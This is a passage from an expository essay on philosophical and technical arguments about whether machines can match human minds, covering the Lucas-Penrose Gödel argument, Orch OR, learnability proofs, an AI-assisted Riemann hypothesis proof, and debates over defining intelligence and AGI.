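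Critics of language models often conflate these claims. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments by the kind of limit they assert. Some critics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, others that doing so would take too long, and others that a model could not learn to do it from a realistic amount of data. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about what computers can do in principle. Lucas and Penrose, however, do argue about what computers can do in principle.

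### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from the axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it neither proves nor disproves some statements about whole numbers.

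Gödel gave every statement and proof in system F a code number, so that some statements about numbers also describe what F can prove. He then constructed a statement, now known as F's Gödel sentence, that in effect reads "This statement has no proof in system F". Suppose F did prove it. F includes enough arithmetic to check proofs, so F would also prove that the statement has a proof, which is the negation of the Gödel sentence. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the Gödel sentence has no proof in F, and since that is what it asserts, it is true.

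*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that Gödel's original theorem assumed a stronger condition than consistency. Gödel needed the stronger condition to show that F can't disprove the sentence either, but Lucas's argument doesn't depend on that result. Many of Lucas's critics rely on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

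### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a human mind can do, including arithmetic.
2. The machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can therefore write down a formal system whose theorems are the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true.
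3. If this system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine does not do everything a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with a new Gödel sentence. A procedure for adding one Gödel sentence after another doesn't help either, because a machine with that procedure also has a Gödel sentence.

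Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then has to find something that machine can't do. If he can do this for any machine his opponent names, no machine is an adequate model.

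Other critics pointed out that a person says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so a machine could store them all, much as Block's machine stores a list of conversations. Lucas answered that he was comparing what a person and a machine could do, not what they actually do in a lifetime.

Even if Lucas is right, a machine could meet every definition of AGI in common use, because none requires a machine to recognize its own Gödel sentence. Lucas granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question that defeats them "rather niggling". He also thought that people might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own, although he would no longer have called it a machine. That exception doesn't cover software, because a program on an ordinary computer never does anything that a Turing machine couldn't.

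### Whether we could know that the system is consistent

Most critics attack the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, a person also has to know that the system is consistent.

This is reasonable for some systems. Mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, because the axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers. But the system in Lucas's argument has to generate everything a human mind could produce as true in arithmetic. If people are machines, knowing that this system is consistent amounts to knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. A consistent machine can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem.

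Lucas replied that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, and that a mind which is not a machine can conclude by informal argument that the system is consistent. But whether the mind is a machine is the point in dispute, so the informal arguments have to be good enough without assuming that it is not.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that people give up a contradiction when they notice it and don't assert just anything, as a truly inconsistent machine would.

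This is a good reply to the idea that human thought is thoroughly inconsistent, but our thought could also contain a well-hidden contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that someone who is unaware of a contradiction may never infer anything from it, and that some systems of logic prevent a contradiction from implying everything. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which rested on common-sense ideas about collections, turned out to be inconsistent. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all, but that wouldn't show that we are consistent.

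The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires a precise description of that system, and the system that describes a human mind may be too complicated for anyone to understand. People could then be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. But then the whole team finds the sentence, so his opponent can ask whether the team is a machine.

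People also seem to have blind spots of the same kind. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. If this doesn't show that Lucas's mind is inferior to everyone else's, a machine's failure to assert its own Gödel sentence may not show much about the machine.

Mathematicians do more than derive theorems from fixed axioms. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes giving a proof from the informal, fallible process of choosing the assumptions to start from, and finds no reason why a machine couldn't do both. Lucas had considered machines that adopt new axioms provisionally and drop them if they lead to trouble. He argued that such a machine would still have a Gödel sentence if it followed definite rules. That is correct provided the machine is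 consistent, so the objection about consistency applies here too.

Turing had suggested that a machine could escape Gödel's theorem if it wasn't required to be infallible. Language models are fallible and sometimes contradict themselves, so the theorem doesn't imply that there is a true statement they can never produce. A model may also accept the Gödel sentence of a particular formal system because the system appears to be consistent, which is the same reason a person accepts it.

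### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human reasoning could settle them. The problems he had in mind concern diophantine equations, such as $x^2+y^2=z^2$, whose solutions must be whole numbers.

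He reasoned that if the mind is equivalent to a machine that proves only truths, then the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but neither the machine nor the mind can prove it. The alternative is that the mind is not equivalent to any such machine.

Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the idea of absolutely unsolvable problems, which would make Gödel an early supporter of Lucas's view. But Gödel also took the other possibility seriously. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes him as saying that the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to understand completely its own functioning", which is close to Benacerraf's suggestion.

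The disjunction assumes that human mathematics is consistent, but mathematicians make mistakes and later withdraw them. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) allows for this by considering the statements that a reasoner eventually settles on and never withdraws. It similarly concludes that if human reasoning is computable and its settled results are consistent in the required sense, there is an absolute limit to what people can prove. Many people would readily accept that finite brains have such a limit, given that mathematics is infinite.

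### Penrose's version

Penrose defended one version of the argument in 1989 and others in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths by a method that they could know to be sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. This conclusion does not rule out a computable method whose soundness nobody could know.

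Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument in the same book much more interesting, though most commentators had ignored it. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that I am a formal system F, in the sense that F captures all my mathematical reasoning. Let F′ be F with this supposition added.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and given the supposition, F′ is sound too.
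3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But given the supposition, F′ captures my reasoning, so it can prove whatever I can work out. This is a contradiction.
6. Therefore no formal system captures my reasoning.

This version partly avoids Benacerraf's objection, because I only have to suppose that I am F, without discovering which system I really am. But it still depends on my knowing that I am sound, and Chalmers argues that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. If he is right, Penrose has refuted the claim that we know we are sound, and we could still be machines. The philosopher Peter Koellner has argued that Penrose's reasoning may face further logical problems even if we grant soundness.

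Penrose replied that mathematicians do make mistakes but can correct them, and that his argument concerns only the truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this far too vague. He gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Penrose could say that Kempe's proof was never unassailable, but the mathematicians who accepted it in the meantime didn't know that. If a belief counts as unassailable only when it turns out to be right, then unassailable beliefs are sound by definition, but nobody can be certain at the time which beliefs they are.

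### Quantum processes in the brain

If brains do something that no computer could simulate, some physical process must be responsible. Penrose thinks this process involves quantum mechanics. But an ordinary quantum computer can calculate only what a Turing machine can, though sometimes much faster, so his proposal requires physics beyond current quantum theory.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would exclude one another in everyday life. Measuring the particle yields only one of them. Penrose proposed that superpositions also collapse by themselves at a certain threshold, and that no computation could reproduce the outcome. He calls this objective reduction.

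The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their structure. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* explains that, in this theory, each tubulin protein in the tubes can be in one of two electrical states or in a superposition of both. Superpositions build up until they reach the threshold and collapse together, which produces a moment of consciousness. Hameroff has proposed that this happens about 40 times a second.

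The evidence comes largely from anaesthesia, which removes consciousness while sparing many other brain functions. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024) reports that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas, as Orch OR predicts. The paper also cites an experiment that found superradiance, a quantum effect in which molecules emit light collectively, in microtubules at room temperature.

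In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) restates the case for a quantum theory of consciousness. He argues that microtubules are a target of anaesthetic gases, and that there is direct evidence of an entangled quantum state in the living human brain that varies with consciousness and performance on memory tasks. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) adds that decades of research on other targets in nerve cells have not fully explained how anaesthetics work.

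Two reviews from 2026 describe gaps in the evidence for Orch OR. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism, and no good evidence that their quantum states last long enough at body temperature. *Quantum theories of consciousness* is more favourable, reporting that a later study broadly replicated the rat result. It also describes a stricter test. If Orch OR is right, stronger anaesthetics should suppress quantum signals in microtubules more than weaker ones do. So far, researchers have found that pattern only in a computer model. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a similar test, measuring whether anaesthetics reversibly weaken the collective light emission.

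The rat experiment is evidence that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but they could matter for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. Cells use them to transport materials, for example, and a drug that stabilizes them may have many effects. Chalmers objects that even a quantum explanation would not make consciousness less mysterious, because it is as hard to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience as it is to see why computation should.

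None of these experiments tests whether the brain does anything non-computable. Superradiance and entanglement are part of standard quantum mechanics, which a computer can simulate given enough time. Even if consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, a Turing machine might still be able to reproduce everything a person does. To support Penrose's claim about computability, researchers would need evidence that objective reduction occurs and that no algorithm can reproduce its results. His main reason for believing that no algorithm can do this is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so he can't use the physical theory to defend that argument.

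### Whether a machine could learn human behaviour from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation. They deny that anyone could build a human-like system by training it on data, which is how companies build language models.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any method of machine learning that people could ever invent. Her data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard is very low. If $B$ is the set of possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of human-like ones in situation $s$, her program $A$ has to satisfy

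$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_n$, where $n$ measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If five out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time. The program has to beat that rate by only a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$, and Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

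Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, which means roughly that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. For example, at a billion steps a second, a method that takes $n^2$ steps handles $n=100$ in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

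Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her problem. She could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each example as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only until someone tests it properly.

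Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is about the wrong data. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a computer could efficiently sample, including those produced by cryptographic functions, whose output is designed to look patternless. Human behaviour is one particular distribution and has a great deal of structure. For example, human chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. A method that can't learn every distribution may therefore still be able to learn human behaviour. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

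Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The mathematics is not specific to people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which machines learned to do years ago. The same reasoning would even imply that no machine can learn to distinguish dark pictures from light ones.

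Van Rooij and colleagues say that real engineering must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's task, because their idealized conditions make her task easier. Perfect data do make it easier, but she must also cope with every distribution, which makes it harder, perhaps by far more. The result therefore does not set a minimum difficulty for real engineering.

Their low standard is also a problem because language models already predict what people will write next far better than chance, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they did the actual human. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that these successes involve fairly simple situations and will not extend to more complex ones. That prediction is reasonable and worth testing, but their theorem does not prove it.

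Guerzhoy does not prove that machines can learn human behaviour. He thinks a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to allow for a learning system's built-in tendencies. Networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than systems without such a design, and a suitable design for human behaviour may or may not exist. The lack of a definition therefore makes it harder to prove that human-level AI is infeasible, and harder to support a claim that someone has achieved it.

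In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes produced people, then either producing human-level language is not intractable or something extraordinarily improbable happened on Earth. This gives some reason for optimism, but a single success doesn't refute intractability, which concerns how the resources needed grow as problems get larger. Evolution also had billions of years and did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

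### What AI's mathematical results show

Lucas and Penrose both based their arguments for a limit on machines on what mathematicians can do. In June 2026, a writer on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) praised an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. But he saw "a huge chasm" between such problems and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. He did not expect to see a proof about one of them, P versus NP, in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both.

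The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, strictly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that an AI had proved a weaker version and that human experts had worked through the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

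According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for mathematics. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). People still had to confirm that the code correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis. The day after the announcement, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

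The proof shows that AI can contribute decisively to mathematics at this level. It also shows that the gap between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium Problems was smaller than it looked in June, although the prediction about P versus NP may still be right. Because Alpöge guided the search, the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

Lucas claimed that for each consistent machine there is a particular statement it can't prove, called its Gödel sentence. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean's formal system, so it is not that system's Gödel sentence. The proof therefore does not refute Lucas, who never denied that machines could prove difficult theorems.

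The result bears more directly on Gödel's disjunction. Mathematicians had shown decades earlier that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain diophantine equation has no solutions. That made it a candidate for the kind of problem Gödel thought might be absolutely unsolvable, but it has turned out to be solvable. There are infinitely many other diophantine equations, so this doesn't show that humans can solve all such problems.

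The proof also complicates Penrose's view that mathematicians see that a statement is true because they understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, mathematicians accept the hypothesis largely because they trust Lean. Trusting Lean includes believing that its formal system is consistent, and they would need the same belief to accept that system's Gödel sentence. Claude can give the same reasons for accepting both the hypothesis and the Gödel sentence.

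Whether human thought is computation remains open. A person and a computer can arrive at the same theorem by very different processes, and the finished proof doesn't show how either of them found it. For example, Alpöge and Claude worked together on a proof that contains 17 million lines of code. Claude's contribution was certainly computation, but no one can tell from the code whether Alpöge's was too.

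## Whether research needs a definition before it can progress

AI research has progressed although researchers still don't agree on what intelligence is, which suggests that it can do without a definition. Pei Wang disagrees, arguing that everyone who works on AI is already using one.

### Definitions that researchers never state

Wang accepts that many scientific concepts get good definitions only once the research has matured, and he doesn't ask anyone to stop work until the field agrees on one. But a researcher has to decide what to build and how to tell whether it works, and those decisions amount to a working definition, even for someone who thinks discussing definitions is a waste of time. A researcher who never states that definition has chosen a research direction without comparing it with the alternatives.

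Wang sorts working definitions by how the machine is supposed to resemble a person. Researchers may try to copy the structure of the brain, reproduce human behaviour, solve the problems that people need intelligence to solve, reproduce separate mental functions such as planning, or find a general principle of rational decision that people and machines could share. These aims lead to different work. Someone modelling the brain counts a more faithful simulation of neurons as progress even if it does nothing useful, while someone who only wants problems solved doesn't care whether the method resembles anything in the brain. Wang compares the difference between these two aims to the difference between wanting to fly as a bird does and wanting to fly by any means.

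Wang thinks the projects won't meet in the end, either as different routes to one place or as parts of one whole. He compares them to a Chinese poem's views of a mountain, which looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. A machine built to match one view of the human mind need not match any other, so success in one project may not help the others. A single project with incompatible aims can also have problems that no technical solution will fix.

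The history of language models only partly supports this. One line of research has produced systems that pass for people in conversation, solve hard mathematical problems and summarize documents, so behaviour, capability and several mental functions improved together. Wang claims only that they need not improve together, but they have done so more than one would expect if each belonged to a separate field.

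Wang is more persuasive about learning. Machine-learning researchers commonly define it as running an algorithm on data to produce a model, which then does the task. Wang calls this definition exact, simple and fruitful, but narrower than human learning, since people keep learning while they act. Language models mostly fit the narrow definition. Developers train a network and release it, and it doesn't change as people use it, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The definition may not be the main cause of this, because developers also freeze a model before release to save money and to be able to test it.

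### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar argument about the goal of the whole field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They expect readers to dismiss the dispute over the word "general" as semantics, but argue that semantics matter a great deal when defining a field's end goal. Researchers who believe that human intelligence is general may settle for imitating humans, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider far too limited an aim.

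Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialized for the tasks that mattered to human survival and don't notice how much they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since one is talking about what is possible in principle and the other about what people can do with limited resources.

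Goldfeder and colleagues require an end goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because it treats human breadth as general. They say nobody can assess OpenAI's charter definition, because the list of tasks keeps growing. The objection about consistency applies only to the label, since Hendrycks and colleagues could delete the word "general" and keep their ten domains and scores.

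The proposed replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. Researchers would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but Goldfeder and colleagues, unlike Chollet, don't want to compare machines with people.

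SAI has trouble meeting the paper's own third requirement. The paper leaves "useful" undefined and says that others can debate it, but the word decides which tasks outside the human range count, just as "economically valuable" does in OpenAI's charter. Speed also needs a unit, because a system that learns a game in ten rounds but needs a week of computing is quick if measured in rounds and slow if measured in computing time. Since nobody can test a system on every task that humans can do, someone still has to choose a sample.

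Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best AI systems to be specialists, because a system that concentrates its resources on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many. They say the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. This prediction hasn't held up well in mathematics, where Claude does well despite being a general-purpose assistant. They could reply that Claude may be specialized internally, as they say of models that send different inputs to different parts of the network. But if that counts as specialization, a single AI could fold both proteins and laundry.

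They also use SAI to argue for particular designs, especially world models, which are internal simulations that a system uses to plan. They are pessimistic about models that write one word at a time, because errors build up. Suppose each word has an independent probability $e$ of being a mistake. The probability that $n$ words contain no mistake is then

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$, this is about 37% for 1,000 words and about 0.005% for 10,000. But a mistake ruins the result only if nobody corrects it, and a model can check its work and try again. Alpöge and Claude could produce a correct proof 17 million lines long because Lean rejects faulty steps. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI does not require a particular architecture, so their case for world models needs separate support.

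*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes an aim with a very similar name but a different meaning. Kriuk says a system has adaptive intelligence to the extent that it performs well on varied tasks without any settings that people have to choose, such as how fast the network should adjust during training. He thinks naming this aim will change what researchers measure and build. A team that followed Kriuk would try to remove settings, while one that followed Goldfeder and colleagues would try to shorten learning time. A system could improve in one respect while getting worse in the other.

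### Concepts that became precise late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2013 against waiting for a precise definition. Its *What is Intelligence?* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that you have to achieve precision "as you go along". It also quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who says that precise definitions usually come at the end of the original research in a field. His example is the concept of number, which mathematicians defined in the modern sense only in the twentieth century, thousands of years after people began to calculate.

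MIRI gives the square root of −1 as another example. Mathematicians used it for about two hundred years without knowing what it meant, because it shortened their work and led to correct results. A sixteenth-century formula for solving $x^3=15x+4$ uses the square root of −121 along the way and gives the answer 4. Anyone who distrusted the method could check that $4^3$ and $15\times4+4$ are both 64. The undefined concept did little harm here because people could check the results without using it. People can also check an AI's answer to an equation without using the concept of intelligence, but they can't check a claim that the AI is intelligent that way.

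The self-driving car is a closer parallel. MIRI points out that people had defined it only vaguely since the 1930s. The term might cover a car that follows a buried cable, a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but could make only preprogrammed turns, or a car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995. The lack of a precise definition doesn't seem to have slowed the engineers much.

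The engineers did have precise measures, including accident rates, speed and how often a car got stuck. They also had a clear goal, which was a car that could take people where they wanted to go without a driver. A definition states what a word applies to, a measure gives a number for comparing systems, and a goal is what people are trying to achieve. The engineers needed a goal and measures, but could leave the definition vague. MIRI concedes that AI researchers are in a weaker position, because they have many precise measures but can't easily tell how much improving on any of them contributes to AGI.

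The 2016 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), reproduced in AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), says that the lack of an accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow". It says people who work on AI have instead followed a rough sense of direction and an urge to "get on with it". The report adds that a definition is still important and adopts one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who describes intelligence as the quality that lets something function appropriately and with foresight in its environment.

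The passage gives no evidence that vagueness "probably" helped, though it could have. If the field had defined AI in 1960 as reasoning with logical rules, it might have excluded people who worked on neural networks. This is a reason to be relaxed about which research counts as AI, but a team that has to decide what to build next year needs something more definite.

### How thermometers improved the concept of temperature

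The history of temperature shows that people can measure something before they can define it. In the early 1600s, experimenters used glass tubes in which trapped air expanded and moved a column of liquid. The tubes showed that one thing was warmer than another, but they had no common scale. Later, instrument makers marked their thermometers at fixed temperatures, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, so that people in different cities could compare readings.

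Thermometers soon showed that people had been using one word for both temperature and the amount of heat. In about 1760 the chemist Joseph Black observed that a thermometer in melting ice stays at the freezing point until the ice has gone, although heat keeps flowing in. The amount of heat in something therefore had to be different from its temperature.

Measuring temperatures between the fixed points was harder. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points can disagree by several degrees in between, because the liquids expand differently. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already need to know the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a partial way around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed. He preferred air thermometers because they agreed closely even when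 filled to different densities, while mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the behaviour of an ideal heat engine, which doesn't depend on any particular substance. Physicists could use his definition to calculate a real thermometer's error and correct for it. The definition came some two and a half centuries after the first instruments, and he could hardly have arrived at it without them.

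This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test intelligence before defining it, though thermometers had an advantage that intelligence tests lack. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings of how much hotter one bath of water was than another, but they usually showed the same bath as hotter. Intelligence tests can rank the same two subjects in opposite orders. Deep Blue would beat any child at chess, but the child would do better at nearly everything else. Researchers may therefore be closer to Black's position than to Thomson's. They may have to split intelligence into several quantities, as Black separated heat from temperature, before they can define it well.

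### Replacing the word

In the meantime, people can say what they mean without using the word "intelligence", much as a player in the party game Taboo has to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "pitch". Chalmers uses this technique to test whether a dispute is about words, but it can also help people choose what to work on. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* explains the technique with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says yes because he means vibrations in the air, while Barry says no because he means an experience in somebody's mind. They have nothing left to argue about once each says what he means.

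The essay then applies the method to intelligence, starting from Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Spelling out the meaning shows that this definition isn't quite right, which was hard to see from the word "intelligence" alone. A gift of ten billion dollars would make someone much better at achieving goals without making them more intelligent. So the essay divides the ability to achieve goals by the resources used, and ends up with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is also MIRI's working definition.

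The technique works only if the replacement is clearer than the original. "Efficient cross-domain optimization" still doesn't specify which domains count, or how to add up money, time and computing power. A company that says it is working towards AGI could instead say that it wants a model that can finish a month-long software project without help four times out of five. Outsiders could then check whether it had succeeded. They could also ask whether the goal was worth pursuing, which replacing the word doesn't settle.

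### What language-model researchers optimized

The researchers who developed language models worked in much this way, whether or not they thought of it as avoiding a definition. For years they mainly tried to reduce prediction error. On a test text of $T$ words, the usual measure of error is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, $w_t$, after reading all the words before it. If a model gave the correct word a probability of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/4, its errors were 1, 3 and 2 bits, and its average error was 2 bits. A better model has a lower average on the same text.

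At this stage, research needed a measure, and a language model's error in predicting the next word was a very good one. It was exact and easy to compute, and nobody had to say what intelligence is to use it. By 2020, researchers had found that the error fell smoothly as they used larger networks, more text and more computing power, so they could estimate how much a bigger model would reduce it. They were much less able to predict which new tasks the bigger model could do.

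But nobody wanted low prediction error for its own sake. Once developers began to reward models for highly rated replies and correct solutions, they needed a goal, because they had to decide which answers were good. Their choices affected the result: if raters prefer confident answers, training makes a model more confident whether or not it is right. Rewarding correct solutions was easiest in mathematics and programming, where problems with checkable answers are most plentiful. Wang's warning applies here, though researchers followed an available measure more than anybody's definition.

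Benchmarks caused a different difficulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real software. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on it rose from 60% to nearly 100%. When the best models score nearly 100%, a benchmark can't show which of them is better, or whether next year's model improves on them. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey that The Decoder describes, found that AI agents failed about one attempt in three. The figures don't conflict, because the tasks were different, but anyone who treated the benchmark as a measure of whether AI can do a programmer's job would have been misled.

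When a benchmark is saturated, researchers can write harder questions of the same kind, which requires only a new measure. They can also ask what the old questions left out, as ARC Prize did when it replaced puzzles with games that a player has to explore, but then they need some account of the ability they want to test. For example, besides writing code, programmers have to work out what the customer needs and decide what not to build. Anyone designing a successor to SWE-bench has to say whether these tasks count as part of software engineering, which requires a definition of software engineering but not of intelligence.

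None of this shows whether a definition would have sped up or slowed down the field's progress, because nobody can rerun the years since 1956 with an agreed definition and compare the results. The same events can also support either side. For decades most of the field neglected neural networks, and in the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Someone who wants definitions can say that researchers went wrong because they had never examined their assumption that intelligence consists of reasoning with rules. An opponent can reply that an official definition adopted in 1980 would have contained that assumption.

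### The case for dropping AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should not make AGI its guiding goal, with or without a definition. The 16 researchers, from companies, universities and nonprofits, describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes these traps worse, not that it created them.

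They call one of the traps the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same term assume that they share a goal. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), which follows a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Klein and Buchanan began by describing AGI as something that can do basically anything a person could do behind a computer, only better. After several changes, they arrived at systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says this description would also fit calculators and automatic telephone switchboards.

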